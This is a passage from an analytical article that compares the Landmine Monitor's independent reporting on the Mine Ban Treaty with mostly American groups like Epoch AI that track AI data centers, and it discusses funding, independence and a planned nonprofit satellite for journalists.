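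Governments outside the treaty don't have to report, but the Monitor covers them anyway. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) names Russia and Myanmar as non-members that used mines extensively. Common Dreams (2025) adds that the Monitor recorded allegations that Iran and North Korea had mined some of their borders. The Monitor didn't need these governments' consent to investigate, which the French plan would have required.

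The Monitor times its report to be useful to diplomats. It released the 2025 edition on December 1, the week the treaty's members met, at a press conference hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025). Delegates from a small country could arrive with figures on every other country without relying on any foreign ministry for them. Members can also use the figures to judge their collective progress. UN News (2025) quotes the Monitor's Katrin Atkins saying that the goal of finishing clearance by 2025 "remains far from being achieved."

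### What the Monitor has changed

In December 2025 Landmine Monitor counted 166 members of the Mine Ban Treaty and 31 countries outside it, including the United States, China and Russia. There is little sign that the Monitor's findings have restrained the non-members that use mines most. It has documented mine use by Russia and Myanmar, and both still use mines. In Grant and Keohane's terms, these governments have not accepted the standard, and the Monitor can penalize them only through bad publicity.

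Russia seems to have influenced its neighbors more than the Monitor has influenced Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began withdrawing from the treaty in 2025 and had all left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine was trying to suspend the treaty during the war. Only the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025.

Progress is easier to find among members. Oman finished clearing its mines in 2025, the first member to do so since 2020, and more than half of the affected members reduced their mined area in 2024. The treaty's deadlines and money for clearance probably contributed more to this progress than the reports did, but the reports let other members see who was falling behind.

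The United States never joined the treaty but was the largest donor to mine clearance and related programs. In early 2025 it froze foreign aid and then ended several of these programs, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). No evidence links either the donations or the cuts to the Monitor's findings.

The Monitor also relies on donors, which have included the governments of Norway and Switzerland, both treaty members. That could discourage it from criticizing members, but it called Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty unlawful, even though Ukraine was at war and had many supporters among the other members. The Monitor was still publishing in 2026, so it survived the wider funding crisis, but it could shrink quickly because it depends on yearly grants.

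### Who the AI trackers answer to

Like the Landmine Monitor, the groups that track AI don't need permission from the countries they study. But nearly all the best-known ones are American. The Federation of American Scientists, the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk are in the United States, and Epoch AI is a nonprofit registered there. Historically, Americans also made most of the outside findings about nuclear tests, silos and warheads, with exceptions from Swedish and New Zealand seismologists and a few European groups.

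Where researchers are based affects which questions seem important to them, as well as which records they can easily find. Much of the research on chip smuggling starts with violations of American export controls, which few people in Brazil or Kenya would have chosen as a starting point.

The cost of satellite images adds to this concentration. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict monitoring group Airwars, told CJR that investigators increasingly need these expensive images before powerful people will believe them. A university in a poor country may have good analysts but be unable to pay for the images.

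Basing a monitoring body in the United States has advantages too. Researchers there have often exposed their own government's secrets. A group in China would probably find it harder to publish an independent inventory of Huawei's sites.

Epoch AI's funding raises a different concern. Its supporters have included Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding. Nothing suggests that the payment influenced Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's data centers, but a state using those estimates in a dispute with the United States would have to expect questions about the payment.

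Suppose Kenya wanted to know whether a particular Chinese data center had exceeded an agreed limit. Under the French plan, Kenya could have asked for an investigation, though China could have refused it. Kenya can also ask Epoch AI to investigate, or offer to pay for a study, but Epoch AI has no duty to agree. Its staff decide which sites to add and which to update first.

Kenya would have a better chance of checking work that Epoch AI had already done. A Kenyan analyst could repeat the comparison of Omaha's cooling towers with the permit. Kenya and other excluded states have more need of the estimates for Horinger, but their analysts would have no way to confirm the share of racks in use or the type of chips there.

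The Landmine Monitor had an advantage over AI trackers because its parent coalition united groups from many countries around a treaty they all supported. No comparable coalition for monitoring AI seems to exist, and there is no treaty for one to form around.

### Common Space

The nonprofit Common Space plans a satellite for journalists and aid organizations, which would give them something closer to the third stage of the French plan. Its cofounder Bill Greer, who used to manage projects at Maxar (now Vantor), told CJR that he wants to avoid financial ties to the United States "or any government."

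The project still has to raise the money to build and launch the satellite. It also needs rules to prevent abuse, since an armed group could pose as an aid organization to get images of its enemies. Those rules would have to cover whether governments could be customers. If governments were excluded, a state would have to persuade a journalist or an NGO to request the images, and would again depend on someone else's interest in the question.

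The satellite would also need a government license, and Common Space is looking for a jurisdiction outside American control. An EU country might not be independent enough, since in July 2026 the EU agreed to an American request to delay releasing its own free satellite images.
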